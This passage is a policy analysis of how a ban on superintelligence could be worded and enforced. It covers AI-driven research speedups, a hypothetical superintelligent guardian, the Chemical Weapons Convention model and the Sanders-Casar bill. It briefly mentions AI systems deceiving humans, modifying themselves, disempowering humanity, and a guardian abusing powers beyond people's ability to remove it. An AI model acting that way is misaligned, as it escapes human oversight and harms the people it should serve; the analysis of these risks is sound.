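Lead times may shrink as AI takes over more research. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that METR attributed most of this speedup to using AI in research and development.

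Scher and colleagues want their agreement to take effect before anyone builds AI that can automate AI research. METR's finding suggests part of this automation has already happened. A hidden group that kept a copy of a strong model could use it to write code and look for better algorithms, so the agreement's 2025 assumptions about lead times may already be too generous. The group would not necessarily work twice as fast, because it would lack Anthropic's large clusters for testing ideas.

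The estimate carries over poorly to laboratory biology. An AI can often check a change to a training program within hours, but finding out whether an altered line of human cells is healthy can take months. If a fraction w of a project's time goes on work that AI makes k times faster, the new lead time is

L × (1 − w + w/k)

where L is the old lead time. The values of w here, and the two years for the algorithm, are invented.

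| Project | L | w | Lead time if k = 2 | Lead time if k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New training algorithm | 2 years | 90% | 1.1 years | 5 months |
| Human brain emulation | 20 years | 50% | 15 years | 11 years |
| Enhanced scientists, including childhood | 26 years | 10% | 24.7 years | 23.7 years |
| Laboratory stage of genetic enhancement | 5 years | 50% | 3.8 years | 2.8 years |

The total time needed to produce enhanced scientists wouldn't shrink much, because they would still have to grow up. But the guardian needs to interrupt the laboratory stage, and that could shrink by almost half. Emulation may speed up more than the table suggests, because PATHFINDER has already made one step, checking brain maps, far more than ten times faster.

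### Whether a superintelligent guardian would do better

A superintelligent guardian would detect and respond to violations of a ban faster than human inspectors, who read slowly, get tired and sometimes take bribes. It could compare every electricity bill, chip sale and scientific paper at once, and its robots might reach a suspicious site within hours.

It should also make fewer mistakes. In the earlier example of a search for pooled home computers, a detector that was wrong 5% of the time flagged more than 50 innocent owners for each pool member. One that was wrong 0.1% of the time would flag only one, though half of those flagged would still be innocent.

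Even a very capable guardian cannot recover information that no sensor has recorded. An incubator in a basement, a brain map in a drawer and an idea in somebody's head leave few traces, so finding them would take more cameras, searches and access to private records. The guardian could use each sensor better, but it would still need the worldwide surveillance Goertzel describes to cover every route.

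There is also a limit to how well a guardian can check software. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no method can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property. A guardian can get around this by allowing only programs that it can check, but it would then have to forbid many harmless programs that it could not prove harmless.

The greatest benefit might be narrowing what the ban has to cover. If a guardian could prove that nobody can build a superintelligence with less than 10^26 FLOP, it could leave home computers alone. People would have to understand the proof or take the guardian's word for it, and they would have little reason to take its word unless they already trusted it.

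The main difficulty with relying on a superintelligent guardian is that, as Muehlhauser and Salamon suggested about the Nanny, people who could build one safely would already have solved most of the problem. Its makers could trust a more limited guardian sooner, but it would share more of the inspectors' weaknesses. Narrow AI that helps human inspectors search sales records is a sensible compromise, but we should not expect it to reach a failure rate of 0.02%.

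### Wording by hardware, method or result

A ban can list forbidden hardware, forbidden research methods or a forbidden result.

| Wording | Pooled computing | New hardware | Emulation | Genetic enhancement | Harmless work also caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware: no unmonitored cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | yes, on paper | only if the chips fit the definition | when somebody runs it on a large cluster | no | climate simulation, drug research, financial modelling |
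| Method: no large training runs, whole human brain scans or repeated embryo selection | yes | yes, if it trains a large model | yes | yes, but not every form | medical AI, brain research, fertility research |
| Result: no superintelligence by any means | yes | yes | yes | only if the definition includes people | little, until the rule adds warning signs |

Hardware is the easiest of these to inspect, because chips exist before anyone uses them. The main drawback is that inspections also burden people who use the same machines for other purposes. Ansari points out that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate models, molecular simulations or financial calculations, and that nobody has published the rate of false alarms. Fixed compute thresholds also go out of date. The computation used to train leading models doubled about every six months, while the EU's threshold stayed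 at 10^25 FLOP.

A ban that lists prohibited methods covers even laboratories that own few chips. It can also be precise, for example by prohibiting the creation of successive generations of human embryos while leaving ordinary IVF legal. But the drafters have to know the dangerous methods in advance, so the ban would miss any kind of AI that nobody had thought of when it took effect. Researchers could also see from the list which methods remain legal.

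A ban on superintelligence itself, however it is built, covers unknown methods, but inspectors cannot observe a superintelligence until it exists, when it may be too late to act. In practice, such a ban has to rely on signs that one is coming.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, combines a broad ban with narrow lists. Its general purpose criterion treats any toxic chemical, or any precursor used to make one, as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Three lists name the chemicals that countries must declare and inspectors must check. Chlorine is on none of the lists because people need it to purify water, but the convention still bans its use as a weapon.

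The criterion also covers chemicals that the lists miss. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned a former Russian spy with a Novichok nerve agent. The attack violated the convention even though the agent was not on the lists. The member countries later added Novichok agents to the lists so that inspectors could look for them, and the change took effect in June 2020.

A similar rule could cover all four routes. Equipment, brain maps or cells would be illegal if somebody intended to use them to create a superintelligence, or if their type and quantity did not fit a stated peaceful purpose. For example, an epilepsy laboratory does not need 16,000 fast microscopes, and an infertility clinic does not need a fourth generation of embryos in a dish. Both could continue their ordinary work, and the law would not have to list every legal machine.

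Purpose is a weaker test for AI than for poison, because a company could create a superintelligence by accident while trying to make a better assistant. The commentary in the annotated draft treaty notes that the international ban on blinding lasers covers weapons specifically designed to blind people, and does not stop anyone from making such a device accidentally. The draft treaty therefore also forbids activities that materially advance towards superintelligence, whatever the developer intends. Quantity is a weaker test too, because the amount of computing power that is dangerous keeps shrinking.

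Inspectors still need lists, so the guardian has to update them quickly. In the annotated draft, the agency's director-general can immediately change the training limits, the size of cluster that needs monitoring and the boundaries of forbidden research. The changes lapse after thirty days unless the council approves them. The council has 24 hours to seek consensus, after which it can decide by a majority of those voting. Ten of the fifteen members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough. This process is much faster than the Novichok amendment, and no single country can veto a change, as one could in the version by Scher and colleagues.

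The emergency power does not mention technical definitions. If a 40-nanometre analog chip turned out to train AI well, the director-general could restrict research on it that day but could only propose changing the 28-nanometre definition that exempts it. Factories could legally keep making the chip in the meantime. Adding definitions to the emergency power would fix this, but it would also let one official decide for a month which products need inspection.

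### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, seeks to ban superintelligence and its warning signs. It has not become law. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports penalties of up to 20 years in prison in some cases.

According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill covers systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and systems that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Neither definition depends on hardware, so using pooled training or analog chips would not exempt a developer. Both definitions concern AI systems, so they appear to exclude enhanced people.

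Whether a ban covers brain emulations could depend on a few words in its definition of superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed to cover systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. If an emulation counts as an AI system, that wording would ban a faithful copy of one ordinary person. According to Stan, the definition in the introduced bill would apply only if the copy became better than people. The summary would also have a new federal agency supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, which could mean killing an emulated person.

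The bill tries to act earlier by also banning systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as any characteristic that could lead to superintelligence. It lists six, and any one of them would make a system illegal. Reason quotes the first, "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and also mentions hacking into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds helping people design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans and modifying the system's own functions.

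A ban based on these signs would cover several routes before anyone reached superintelligence. An emulated person could lie, and one who had been an AI researcher could probably continue that work, so a human emulation would be illegal almost as soon as it worked. But the signs would not apply to a brain scan or an embryo laboratory, because neither is an AI system.

Read literally, the bill's ban on precursors would also cover a lot of harmless software. A poker program deceives people when it bluffs, and a spam filter changes its own functions when it learns from new messages. Reason's main objection is that the bill would outlaw models already in use, because its sponsors say that today's models can hack into computers and automate AI research. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, but the pause is separate from the ban on precursors.

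A supporter of the bill could reply that the warning signs are supposed to appear well before superintelligence, and that the bill is meant to stop today's most advanced developers. This is a reasonable reply for AI research automation, which METR's estimate suggests is already speeding up progress. It is much less convincing for deception or self-modification, which simple programs can do. Measured thresholds, such as how much a system speeds up research in a controlled test, would be better warning signs than a list of abilities that a system either has or lacks.

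The temporary pause uses a standard that is easier to measure. Stan reports that it covers systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, about 20 times as many as Covenant-72B used, the largest of the pooled runs described earlier. It would therefore not cover pooled runs of the present size. Casar has also suggested a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. However, Reason notes that the current bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it.

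The bill's other limitation is that its ban would at first apply only in the United States, though it would direct the country to seek international agreements. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that an agreement between the two countries without worldwide enforcement might hold for a couple of years. Emulation and genetic enhancement would both take longer than that to develop, so a national ban would probably end before either route mattered.

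### Narrower mandates

A guardian could monitor the slow routes without banning them. At first it would only keep a register of large brain-scanning projects, new AI hardware and laboratories that make human eggs, so medicine would lose little. It would tighten the rules when one of them reached an agreed milestone, such as an accurate emulation of a mouse brain, a competitive language model trained on analog chips, or a healthy child born from a laboratory-made egg.

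A ban triggered by a milestone may come after most of the dangerous knowledge is already public. A ban on human emulation after a successful mouse emulation could still stop the scanning, but it could not withdraw a learning algorithm that the mouse project had published. By then, companies and patients would also depend on the technology and resist new rules. Milestones work best if governments agree beforehand what happens at each one, and they suit scanning much better than the search for algorithms.

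The guardian could act only at chokepoints instead of supervising whole fields. It would inspect chip factories, fleets of microscopes and the few groups able to make human eggs. Ansari argues that monitoring hardware need not be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, as it does with the seals nuclear inspectors use. This makes monitoring more feasible, and the guardian would have little reason to enter people's homes.

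But chokepoints disappear as technologies spread. Ansari warns that the period in which a few companies dominate advanced chipmaking is getting shorter, while meters built into chips are still years away. A guardian that relied on these meters might not get them until rivals had found other suppliers. This approach also does little about people who pool chips they already own, or about theorists who need no scarce equipment.

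Fewer routes matter if the mandate has an end date. A child conceived after a ten-year mandate began could not become a researcher before it ended, so the guardian would not need to police reproduction. Human emulation would also be unlikely to arrive in that time. A shorter mandate also carries less accumulated risk. If 50 projects run each year and each has a 0.1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 39% over ten years and 78% over thirty.

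Marcus (2026) takes a similar position in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. He opposes a permanent ban by one country but says a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for a number of years, until people have much better ideas about regulation and alignment.

If the mandate ended on a fixed date, rivals could legally collect chips, data and staff beforehand and start training that day. Researchers also might not know how to make superintelligence safe by then. The mandate could instead end when a condition is met, but that condition would need to include progress on alignment. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would end once the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules, which a government could do without any such progress. The bill's separate ban on superintelligence would remain.

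Renewable terms would reduce the problem. The guardian's mandate would expire after ten years unless governments found that nobody yet knew how to build a safe superintelligence and voted for another term. The guardian would have to keep records on slow routes from the first term, even if it did not restrict them. Otherwise a second term could begin with enhanced children already ten years old and no record of who had created them. The vote would also give governments a chance to remove a guardian that had abused its powers, if it was still weak enough for them to do so.
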